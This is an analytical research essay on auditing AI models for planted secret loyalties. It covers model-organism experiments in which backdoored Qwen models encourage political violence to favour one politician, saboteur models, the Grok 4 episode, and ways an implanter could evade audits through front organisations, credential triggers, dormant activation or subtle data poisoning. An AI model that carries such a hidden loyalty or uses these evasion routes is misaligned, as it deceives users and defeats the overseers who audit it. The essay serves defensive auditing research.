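# Secret loyalties in AI and the limits of audits that test a list of likely beneficiaries

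## How an audit by list of beneficiaries works and what it assumes

An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government, a company or a single person. The model does most of its work as its users expect, but in some circumstances it biases its advice, code or other actions in that actor's favour. People usually compare such a model to a spy inside an institution, but copies of one model can work in thousands of institutions at once.

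Some of the concern about secret loyalties comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. It treats secret loyalties as one of three main risk factors. Foreign adversaries or government officials might plant one, but the report ranks the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. A chief executive whose workforce was mostly AI systems could order them to make the next generation of systems loyal to the executive, and no human employee would need to know. The report recommends that developers audit their models for such loyalties, but how to do this well is still unsettled. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists effective auditing protocols among the results the stream hopes to help produce.

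In one proposed method, referred to here as a shortlist audit, auditors list the people and organisations most likely to plant a loyalty in a model, then test the model for favouritism towards each of them.

### Who is loyal to whom, and when

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and this has not been disclosed to the model's operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. The paper calls the favoured actor the principal.

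An auditor needs to distinguish three roles in a secret loyalty. The implanter is the person or body that plants the loyalty. The principal is whoever or whatever the model is loyal to, as the model represents it. The beneficiary is the actor who actually gains. Often one person fills all three roles, as when a chief executive plants a loyalty to themselves. But if an engineer paid by a foreign government plants a loyalty to that government, the engineer is the implanter and the government is the principal. If the model serves a charity that a financier secretly controls, the charity is the principal and the financier is the beneficiary.

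Definitions also differ on how secret the loyalty has to be. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* requires that it escape both behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. By that definition, a loyalty that an audit detects would not count as secret. Kwon and colleagues require only that nobody has disclosed the loyalty. Their definition is more useful for judging an audit because it leaves open whether a given test would find the loyalty.

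The same agenda classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects what the model does. A specific word, password or signal sets off the narrowest loyalties, while with the broadest the model looks for a chance to help the principal in every interaction. Action space breadth is how freely the model can choose what to do. It may carry out one action that the implanter fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code, or it may use its own judgement about what would serve the principal. A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions is close to an ordinary backdoor, which is a trained link between a trigger and a response. Kwon and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current methods can produce the broad kinds.

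Activation breadth affects how likely a test is to trigger the loyalty, and action space breadth affects what the auditor should look for. If the implanter fixed one action, a test that leaves no room for that action will find nothing. A model that improvises could show favour in almost any task where the principal has something to gain, but it could also hold back if it assesses acting as too risky at that moment, as Kwon (2026) points out in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*.

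The first secret loyalties that researchers built on purpose have narrow activation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to test detection methods. They started from three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model. When a conversation gave evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help one politician, the models encouraged the user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would favour that politician. Otherwise, they behaved as standard assistants. The circumstances in which a planted loyalty affects what a model does are its activation condition. Lamerton and Roger define a loyalty as narrow if outputs that favour the principal become measurably more probable than in the original model, and only while the activation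 condition holds.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

A widely used product has already behaved somewhat like this, apparently without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views. TechCrunch replicated the behaviour on several topics, including US immigration and abortion, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. The independent researcher Simon Willison reproduced it at the first attempt, though in *Grok* (2025) he says only that it happens "sometimes".

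xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted four days later, was that the model reasoned its way there. As an AI it had no opinion, it knew that it was xAI's model, and so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. xAI adjusted the model's prompts. It also said that this was not the policy it wanted and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported.

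If that account is right, nobody planted a loyalty in Grok 4, so it had no secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define the term. Their companion conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), uses a looser wording that doesn't mention intention, and Grok 4 might fit it. Any loyalty was also not very secret, since users could read the reasoning in which the model mentioned Musk.

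The case is useful because a shortlist audit would have caught it easily. The owner of the company that trained a model belongs near the top of any list of likely beneficiaries. Ordinary political questions brought out the behaviour, and anyone could count the recorded searches. An auditor could also have compared how often Grok 4 looked up the owner with how often it looked up other technology executives or politicians when answering the same questions.

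### Why the list might be short

The argument for listing candidates has three versions, each more specific than the last. Kwon contrasts loyalties with backdoors, whose triggers could be nearly anything, from a string of characters to a pattern of pixels, so a defender cannot check every possibility. A loyalty has to be to someone, and Kwon calls the set of plausible principals "potentially enumerable": nation-states, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations, and particular AI labs.

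Testing a list of likely beneficiaries requires fewer searches than looking for triggers, but each takes much more work, and Kwon does not claim that this approach makes detection easy. A defender can check a suspected trigger by running the input and looking at the output, but checking for loyalty to one actor requires tests across many contexts, a way to tell systematic favouritism from noise, and possibly a look inside the model. In return, the defender gets a bounded set of well-formed questions, such as whether a model is loyal to its developer. Kwon adds that the defender is in a worse position when a password activates the loyalty.

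*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a post from spring 2026, makes essentially the same argument and credits Kwon with it. It compares secret loyalties with other reasons an AI might scheme, that is, deceive its overseers while appearing to cooperate. A goal that emerged by accident in training could be for almost anything; the stock example is making paperclips. Someone who plants a loyalty, by contrast, has a short list of principals to choose from, and defenders can mostly know it in advance. The post names lab employees, government officials and other actors in the supply chain. This list differs somewhat from Kwon's, which consists mostly of powerful actors who might want a loyal model, such as a terrorist organisation. The post leans towards people who could get access to a model during its development, such as a junior engineer.

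In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) estimates the number of likely beneficiaries. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates among senior officials in adversarial states (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), senior officials in the United States and allied governments, and the leadership of AI companies. Technical insiders with access to training infrastructure add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority candidates. Banerjee considers the list small enough to be tractable with or without the insiders.

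These are rough guesses with no derivation, and 25 seems low. A list of 25 names covering only ten governments and companies would have two or three names for each. That is enough for presidents and chief executives, but it leaves little room for their deputies, relatives or political parties, any of whom might matter to someone planning to hold on to power.

The defender also infers whom the model would serve from what they know about who could plant a loyalty, or would want to. That works when implanter, principal and beneficiary are the same person. The spring 2026 post itself observes that the attacker is an intelligent adversary who can study the audit and keep refining the planted disposition until the model passes. Against a shortlist audit, it is easier to choose a principal whom nobody would think to list, and the implanter can do this because they can predict the list about as well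 as the defenders can.

### From names to a test

Kwon and colleagues say a comprehensive evaluation would need a prioritised set of principals, scenarios in which those principals' interests are at stake, and matched controls. In practice an auditor would begin by ranking candidates by their means and motive. Banerjee's two tiers suggest thorough testing for the top two dozen or so and lighter testing for the rest.

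Next the auditor writes realistic situations in which the candidate stands to gain or lose by what the model does. If the candidate is the head of a technology company, the model might compare that company's bid with a rival's, or summarise a regulator's complaint against it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several forms that favour can take: a model might promote the principal's interests at other people's expense, work harder or ignore constraints when it thinks the principal has given it the task, or flatter the principal or trust the principal's word too readily. So the candidate should be the subject of some tasks and appear to be the person asking in others. When the candidate appears to be asking, the post proposes measuring whether compliance with harmful requests jumps for particular identities. According to the post, simply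 announcing the identity would not work, because a sophisticated attacker would have trained against it. The situations also need to be realistic because models can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them.

The auditor then runs the same situations with matched controls, which are comparable actors put in the candidate's place. A model may treat a president differently from a shopkeeper for good reasons, and the comparison has to rule those out. Lamerton and Roger could compare their loyal models with the originals, but an outside auditor will rarely have a clean copy of the suspect model. The controls substitute for that copy by showing what the model does for other people in a similar position.

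The final step is a comparison of scores. Let favour(x) be the model's average score for favouring actor x over all the situations, where each response might simply count as 1 if it favours x improperly and 0 if it does not. The rule is then:

Flag candidate x if favour(x) − (average favour shown to x's matched controls) > threshold.

Lamerton and Roger audited their mid-sized model using the true principal's name, then repeated the audit with the names of four other politicians. The auditor already knew the principal and the activation condition, so the exercise tested whether the loyalty was specific to one person, not whether anyone could have found it. With a fixed set of prompts, loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of responses for the true principal and in 4% to 8% for the others. The true principal's rate was therefore 10 to 14 percentage points above the average of the other four, so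 a threshold of 5 points would flag the principal and a threshold of 15 would not.

Kwon suggests setting the threshold by looking for treatment that stands out from the random variation in a model's attitudes to entities in general. The auditor therefore has to measure that variation, which takes more than a handful of controls. If an innocent candidate is no different in kind from four controls, it will still come out highest of the five one time in five. For an innocent candidate to come top only one time in a hundred, the auditor would need 99 controls. Real audits can use fewer by considering the size of the gap between the candidate and the controls as well as the ranking, but only if they make some assumption about how widely a model's attitudes normally vary.

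A longer list also produces more false alarms. If the threshold wrongly flags 1% of innocent candidates and the errors are independent, an audit of 25 names has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. An audit of 2,000 names will produce about 20 false alarms. The auditor can raise the threshold to reduce them, but will then miss weaker loyalties. It may be feasible to test Banerjee's larger number of candidates, but somebody still has to investigate the flags.

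Choosing the controls takes judgement. In Lamerton and Roger's three main models, the loyalty appeared in at most one of 100 test conversations that involved a different politician. In a less precise variant, it appeared in 19 of 100, and these cases were concentrated among politicians who resembled the principal politically. If an auditor had used those politicians as controls, they would have received some of the favour too, and the difference between the principal and the controls would have shrunk. If controls resemble the candidate too little, ordinary differences in reputation look like loyalty. The safest course is probably to use several sets of controls, some more similar to the candidate than others, and to check whether the result holds for each set.

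A flag does not show that anyone planted a loyalty deliberately. Grok 4, for example, would have been flagged. The spring 2026 post notes that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be easier to pass off as accidental. It also notes that a loyalty is less incriminating the more prominent its object is in the training data. The next step after a flag is therefore to examine the training data, the access logs and the people who had access.

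### What a clean result assumes

If no candidate exceeds the threshold, the auditor can conclude that the model has no planted dispositions of this sort only by relying on four premises, even with good situations and well-chosen controls. All four held for Grok 4, so it would have been easy to catch, but an implanter can evade the audit by making any one of them false.

1. The beneficiary is on the list, and is the actor whom the model favours. A proxy principal, such as a front organisation, breaks this premise. The model serves the front, and someone else benefits through it. The auditor may well have listed the person who gains, but the model gives that name no special treatment, and the name that would bring the loyalty out is missing.

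2. The loyalty attaches to an identity that the auditor can name. This fails with a bearer principal, meaning whoever presents a given credential, whatever their identity. Swapping names in and out then changes nothing, because the model is not responding to names. Loyalty to an office is a partial case. The spring 2026 post counts a role, such as that of US president, among the possible principals, and an auditor can at least name the person who holds the office today.

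3. The loyalty is to an actor at all. An implanter could plant an abstract aim, such as centralising control, that mentions nobody. There is then no x to put into the formula. Strictly, such a model has no secret loyalty under the definition that Kwon and colleagues give, so an audit for secret loyalties could be correct in passing it while some particular person still stood to gain.

4. The loyalty shows during the test. A loyalty that stays inactive until later breaks this premise even when the right name is at the top of the list. The formula averages over the situations that the auditor thought to write, and favour counts only where the activation condition is present. In Lamerton and Roger's main models the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when its condition held. If one test situation in 50 happened to meet such a condition, and the model treated everyone alike in the other 49,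 the principal's score would exceed the controls' by 1.4 percentage points, which almost any workable threshold would ignore. If none of the 50 met it, the expected difference would be zero.

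## What experiments show about auditing with and without the name

Having the right name on the list gives an auditor only limited help. Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps by auditing their three loyal Qwen-2.5 models, which have about 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used five affordance levels, which set how much an auditor knows or may inspect. Only the auditor's knowledge varied in these experiments, and at every level the auditor could talk to the models but not look inside them.

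### Five levels of knowledge

The auditor used five fixed techniques at each level: asking the model directly whom it served, writing the opening words of its answer and letting it finish, doing the same with a supposedly private scratchpad, dropping the chat format so that the model just continued a text, and letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, and each prompt was run three times, so every model gave 150 responses per level. A response counted as a detection if the model admitted the loyalty or displayed it. The ranges in the table are across the three models.

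| Level | What the auditor knew | Best single technique | All five techniques together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal's name | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | The name and the activation condition | 33% | 5% to 17% |

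Without the name, the auditor found nothing in any model, though zero detections in 150 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The activation condition alone did not help, probably because it involves the politician, so a prompt that mentions nobody can't meet it.

An auditor at level 4 is in the same position as a shortlist auditor who has the right name on the list. The best result at that level was five detections in 30, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. But these fixed techniques are mostly attempts to get the model to confess, whereas a shortlist auditor watches what the model does.

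Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic developed, comes closer to that. An AI agent plays a user over a long conversation, and another model scores the transcript on measures such as how concerning it is. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 conversations for each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the scores of the two larger loyal models were hard to distinguish from those of the original Qwen models. The smallest model's scores were too noisy to compare. They then repeated the level 4 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names in place of the principal's and found no meaningful difference in the results.

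Of all their tests, this one most resembles a shortlist audit. The auditor had the correct name and a set of matched controls and lacked only the activation condition, but the model would have passed the audit.

Petri did better when the auditor knew everything, with the true principal standing out from the substitutes on three of the four scores. The fixed techniques also had a higher detection rate for the true principal, at nine of 50 responses (18%) against two to four for each substitute. But these counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the true principal (10% to 31%) overlaps with those of the substitutes.

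Full knowledge did not always trigger the loyalty, either. Petri had a description of the activation condition, but the three models acted on the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of its conversations, well below their usual 70%. An auditor who can describe the condition still has to write a conversation that activates the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger attribute the low rate to training that produced an especially narrow loyalty, and think an attacker with more resources could make one that activates more reliably. Such a loyalty would be more dangerous in use but should also be easier to trigger in a test.

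### Untouched models that look loyal

Petri also drew apparently loyal behaviour out of unmodified models. At level 5, the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations, while the deliberately loyal version did so in eight. The intervals overlap, so the original may not actually be more prone to such answers. But an auditor with only these transcripts would have had no grounds for suspecting the loyal version rather than the original.

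Lamerton and Roger give a simple explanation in an earlier account of the work. The planted behaviour is helping with a user's request, and weak models often help with requests they should refuse. The original model would presumably have helped supporters of any politician in the same way. Matched controls are meant to reveal this, but Lamerton and Roger swapped the names only for the 7-billion-parameter model, so they did not check whether the original model would do so.

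With the fixed techniques, the untouched models produced no detections at any level, but this result depended on hand-checking by researchers who knew the answer. An automated judge first flagged 106 responses across all the models, and the researchers rejected 35 of them, about a third. Pressing a model with leading questions sometimes produces a false confession of secret loyalty, which the researchers could reject because they knew the true principal, condition and behaviour. A real auditor would not know these and would have pursued some of the 35 as leads.

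It is unclear how far these results carry over to the strongest current models, which are far more capable than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. If a model reliably refuses to help extremists, an exception for one politician's supporters would be easier to spot. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising a test. A detection rate measured on one family of model organisms also depends partly on how researchers built that family. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 small organisms with harmless planted quirks. One audit tool, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from its inner layers, tended to work better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

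### Inspecting the training data

An auditor who has no beneficiary's name to test can still look for a planted loyalty by reading the model's training data. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the data behind three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. Auditors who could only talk to these models almost never detected the loyalty. The models acted on it in 56% to 65% of conversations that met the condition, yet no fixed technique exceeded about 3% at level 4, and Petri with full knowledge caught the behaviour in only 3 of 60 conversations.

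For each version, the researchers drew 100 conversations at random from the training data and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalty, politics or any person. At the highest concentration of poisoned data, 71% of the conversations that received the top rating were poisoned, compared with 60% at the middle concentration and 33% at the lowest.

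Those percentages are rough because they come from seven, five and three flagged conversations. In each of the three samples, the monitor gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations, while the number of poisoned conversations with that rating fell from five to three to one. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, and the monitor did not obviously get worse at recognising them. At these concentrations, a random sample of 100 should contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to somewhat under half of them overall.

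A single conversation may be enough to expose the loyalty. According to the earlier account, a human reviewer would only have to read a handful of flagged conversations to find one in which the model gives practical guidance for political violence, which has no innocent reason to be in post-training data. That conversation would also identify the politician, so inspecting the data can reveal the name that auditors working from a shortlist have to guess.

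This gets harder when a large dataset contains very little poison. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are poisoned and the monitor's error rates stay the same. It would flag about 40 of the 100, along with some 20,000 ordinary conversations, so a reviewer would read about 500 flagged conversations for each poisoned one found. That is tedious but possible, and a second round of automated screening would reduce the number to read.

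The greater weakness is that the poisoned conversations here were blatant. If a loyalty only made a model's summaries of one company slightly more favorable, each training example might look harmless by itself. Lamerton and Roger warn that, according to other recent research, training data can be designed to evade this kind of monitoring entirely. An outside auditor also has to obtain the data and trust that it is complete.

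### Auditing games and benchmarks

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a planted disposition without being told what it was. Four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in its reward model, the automated scorer that stands in for human ratings during training, and to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective.

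AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its first ideas. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning. Conversation alone looks weak here too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on an openly available base in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and found that simple conversational techniques failed to uncover its objective.

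Anthropic also built an agent that wrote tests for behaviours researchers described. In 88% of runs, the test correctly separated models that had the behaviour from models that did not. The tasks and models differ, so the gap between 88% and 13% is not a clean measurement. Still, it is the main argument for lists, because it suggests that an auditor with a specific suspicion can do far more than one with none.

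Neither exercise involved a loyalty, but one large benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), does. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess. One of the behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs across all behaviours. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Giving the investigator summaries of Petri transcripts instead produced a rate of 30.9%, lower than with conversation alone, partly because it followed leads from the summaries and explored less on its own.

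The planted loyalty was among the harder cases. Sheshadri and colleagues list it with the behaviours that ordinary prompting often failed to elicit, and an investigator can't identify a behaviour it never sees. Yet Russia would be on almost anyone's list of likely beneficiaries. The researchers checked their models by generating scenarios from a description of each planted behaviour, and all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. They didn't test the intermediate case, in which an investigator has a list of 25 names, including Russia, but no description. That experiment would be easy to run because the models are public, and it would be a fairer test of a shortlist audit than any published so far.

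A model can sometimes supply the missing name. Another AuditBench behaviour is a kind of group favouritism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both among the versions with weaker training against confession. On the hardest models in the benchmark, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

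An audit can also record evidence of sabotage without identifying the model as a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. A human auditor used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to generate about 2,100 transcripts for each model and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The automated report alone identified only one saboteur. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts and usually scored those transcripts correctly, but the two models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models.

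A shortlist audit also compares averages, so it could miss flagrant cases in the same way. Besides computing the mean for each candidate, auditors should rank that candidate's transcripts and read the worst ones.

### The cost of working through the list

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could find out whom a model serves by testing every plausible pair of principal and activation condition. In their example, each test would need 20 Petri conversations. The table applies that figure to Banerjee's two estimates of the number of candidates, using 50 activation conditions for illustration.

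| | 25 candidates | 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, one test per candidate | 500 | 40,000 |
| Conversations, 50 conditions per candidate | 25,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Expected false flags, 1% per candidate | 0.25 | 20 |
| Expected false flags, 1% per test, 50 conditions | 12.5 | 1,000 |

Treutlein and colleagues audited models with the settings of a real pre-deployment audit, using about 2,100 transcripts per model. Testing 25 names once each would add about a quarter to an audit of that size. Testing those names under 50 conditions would take about 12 times as many transcripts as the entire audit, and testing 2,000 names under 50 conditions would take about 950 times as many.

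Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search computationally prohibitive over even a moderately broad range of possibilities. That seems too pessimistic for the short list. A company that spends billions on computing can afford 25,000 automated conversations about a model it plans to deploy widely. Two million conversations may not be practical, and they might also produce about 1,000 false positives, each of which would wrongly accuse somebody.

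To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per candidate over 50 conditions, the auditor could allow only about one false alarm in 5,000 tests. Twenty conversations can hardly support so strict a threshold, and they may be too few even without it. At level 4, the fixed techniques together detected the loyalty in 3% to 6% of responses. At those rates, an auditor who tried 20 prompts with the correct name would see nothing between 30% and 50% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one detection in the hardest of the three models, the auditor would need about 90 prompts per name. Giving each candidate four matched controls of its own would also multiply every number of conversations in the table by five.

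Auditors can save effort by ranking the candidates, as Lamerton and Roger recommend, and by merging similar activation conditions. They could save more by doing without the conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires a guess about the behaviour but not about what triggers it. The auditor briefly trains a small part of the suspect model, typically 3% to 25% of the adjustable parameters, on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that does not.

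Kane and colleagues first tried the brief training on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. It distinguished these models from controls that did not misbehave, which ten standard prompting attacks failed to do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built from, even when the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the seven do not include the one loyal to Russia.

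If the method works on loyalties, an auditor could train copies of the suspect model to favour each candidate, train others to favour matched controls, and compare how quickly they learn. The number of tests would grow only with the number of candidates. The auditor would still need the candidates' names to write training examples that favour each one.

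## Loyalty to a front organisation

A proxy principal is an actor that the model serves and through which someone else benefits. The obvious kind is a front organisation. An implanter could use either of the two types that Grey Dynamics' *A Guide to Front Organisations’ Role in Intelligence Operations* distinguishes: front companies, which are real businesses that conceal who controls them, and front groups, which look like independent associations or charities.

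A shortlist audit can miss a loyalty to a front organisation because it tests the real beneficiary's name, not the front's. Auditors would probably leave the front off the list even if they had heard of it, because they rank candidates by means and motive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a possible principal as any identifiable actor with the resources and motivation to compromise a model, and a small charity acting as a front has neither. A hidden loyalty to the charity is still a secret loyalty in the ordinary sense, because the charity is an identifiable actor.

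In an invented example, an interior minister secretly controls the Lowfield Institute, a small think tank that publishes on policing and election security. An engineer working for the minister plants a loyalty to the institute in a widely used model. The auditor's list of likely beneficiaries has the minister near the top but omits the institute, which the auditor has never heard of.

### Whether the model knows who is behind the front

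Suppose the model serves Lowfield because it knows that the minister controls the institute. Then the minister is the principal and the institute is only a means. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes a similar distinction, using the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare. An AI that values animal welfare for its own sake may happen to please that person, but the post counts an AI as loyal only if it promotes animal welfare because the person wants it. A model that helps Lowfield for the minister's sake should also help the minister in other ways, and tests that name the minister can detect this.

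A model could also have learned about the connection but rarely act on it. If its loyalty is to Lowfield, it has a reason to protect the minister only when the minister's troubles would hurt the institute. Suppose it favours Lowfield over comparable institutes by 30 percentage points, and one in five of the auditor's situations about the minister also affects Lowfield. The minister's score would then exceed the controls' by about 6 points. The audit would flag the minister if its threshold were 5 points, but not if it were 10.

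If the model doesn't know who controls Lowfield, the minister's name has no effect on it. The table compares this model with one that serves the institute for the minister's sake.

| Test | Model serves Lowfield for the minister's sake | Model does not know who controls Lowfield |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Lowfield's grant application with a rival's | Favours Lowfield | Favours Lowfield |
| Summarise a corruption complaint against the minister | Favours the minister | Ordinary treatment |
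| Advise a parliamentary committee on the minister's powers | Favours the minister | Favours whatever Lowfield has argued for |
| Investigate who funds Lowfield | Protects both | Protects Lowfield, and the minister by accident |

The ignorant model is harder to catch but much less useful. It won't obstruct a police inquiry into the minister's family or undermine a rival in the minister's party, because it has no information connecting them to Lowfield. The minister can recover some of this usefulness by steering the institute. If Lowfield publishes a paper in favour of postponing an election, a model that tracks Lowfield's interests may start to argue for postponement. But a think tank can only take positions that it can defend in public, and the model has to come across them. An auditor who already suspects Lowfield can also look for the effects of this steering by giving the model documents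 in which the institute changes its position, then checking whether the model's advice changes more than it does when other institutes change theirs.

The implanter also cannot be sure that a model that does not know who controls Lowfield will stay ignorant. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* cites an experiment in which a model recognised a historical figure from scattered biographical facts, without ever seeing the name in that training. A capable model with access to news reports might similarly work out who controls Lowfield. Both the implanter and the auditor would find it hard to predict what the model would do then.

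### How much longer the list gets

Although anyone can found another institute, the auditor only needs to test front organisations that exist and matter to a candidate when the audit takes place. If each of 25 candidates has 40 affiliated bodies, the auditor has 1,000 more names to test. This would take 20,000 conversations at 20 per name, but the list is still shorter than the list of up to 2,000 technical insiders that Banerjee thought tractable.

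The figure of 40 is an illustration. A head of government might have hundreds of affiliated bodies, and a junior official two or three. Chains of fronts are a bigger problem than a high count in any one layer. If each of the 1,000 bodies has 40 affiliates of its own, the next layer contains 40,000, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent names would produce about 400 false alarms. An auditor can probably test one layer thoroughly but will have to choose which names to test in the second.

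A front that is many steps removed is less useful to the person behind it, because its gains have to pass back through each step as money, jobs, influence or protection. Auditors can therefore choose which fronts to test first by how useful each would be to that person. They should test an institute that advises parliament early and can leave a dormant company that nobody asks a model about until later.

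### Tracing owners in finance

Banks and company registries face a similar problem when criminals hide behind companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering. It tightened its standard on company ownership in 2022 and explained how to apply the revised standard in *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023).

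A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls an organisation. Only a human being can be one, so an investigator who finds that a second company owns the first must then find out who owns or controls the second. Countries may define ownership by a minimum shareholding, which FATF caps at 25%. But shareholders can easily stay below a threshold. If it is 20%, for example, none of the shareholders in a company with six equal owners counts. The guidance therefore also covers other kinds of control, such as special voting rights, loans that give the lender a say, or the power to appoint most of the senior managers.

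Lowfield would probably be a foundation, and foundations have no shares. The guidance for foundations is to identify who can appoint or remove board members, direct or veto spending, or close the organisation down. An auditor could use the same criteria, but they work less well if the minister has no formal power and the director is simply an old friend. FATF acknowledges that control through relatives and associates is harder to detect, and expects routine collection of ownership records to be less relevant in such cases.

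A US export rule comes closer to what a shortlist auditor would do. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended restrictions on companies named on certain government lists to foreign bodies in which those companies directly or indirectly own at least 50%. The restrictions applied automatically, so officials no longer had to name every subsidiary. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the department suspended the rule that November for a year. An auditor could likewise treat every body that a candidate controls as a candidate. Because nobody owns Lowfield, a test based only on ownership would still miss it.

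The comparison with finance is limited because a bank starts with a company that wants an account and traces its ownership to a person, while an auditor starts with a person and has to find front organisations that could be anywhere. Ownership tracing is therefore most useful after a test has flagged an unfamiliar institute and the auditor needs to know who gains from it.

The auditor also lacks the legal powers that back the financial rules. Countries that follow the standard make companies record their owners and must ensure that someone verifies the records. Even then, the verification may be weak. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* notes that the standard gives little detail on what counts as adequate verification. An outside auditor can read public registers but can't compel a think tank to explain who chose its board.

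Finally, the financial rules are based on control, but a secret loyalty can benefit someone who has no control over the front organisation. An association of security companies that lobbies for wider police powers helps the minister even if the two have never spoken. If an implanter chose that association as the proxy principal, no ownership register would link it to the minister. FATF treats a person who benefits from an organisation's assets as worth investigating if that person is also in a position to control it, but for an auditor the benefit alone is enough reason to investigate.

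Research on Ukraine gives some idea of how common hidden ownership can be. In *The Oligarch Vanishes*, Earle, Shpak and colleagues (2022) compared official ownership records with what investigative journalists had found out about the holdings of Ukrainian oligarchs. More than two-thirds of the firms that the oligarchs controlled used proxies, shell companies, offshore firms or similar arrangements. Powerful people may therefore often hold assets through such structures, at least where they fear that someone will seize their property. Journalists had traced all of these firms, so the figure leaves out any they missed.

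### What a front costs the implanter

A front makes it less likely that anyone will trace the loyalty to the person who planted it, but that person gives up some control. Lowfield has its own interests, including donors, a good reputation and access to the next interior minister. If a corruption scandal breaks, denouncing the current minister may be best for the institute, and a model loyal to Lowfield might help write the statement.

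This matters more when the implanter leaves more to the model's judgement. If the model carries out one predetermined action, the implanter can choose one that suits both the institute and the minister. A model that decides for itself what would help Lowfield will eventually face a case where their interests differ. The institute's interests are also hard to define. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists puzzles that arise even when the principal is one person, such as whether to follow their instructions or promote their values, and what to do when their values change. When the principal is an institute, the model also has to decide whether to go by its board, its staff or its founding charter.

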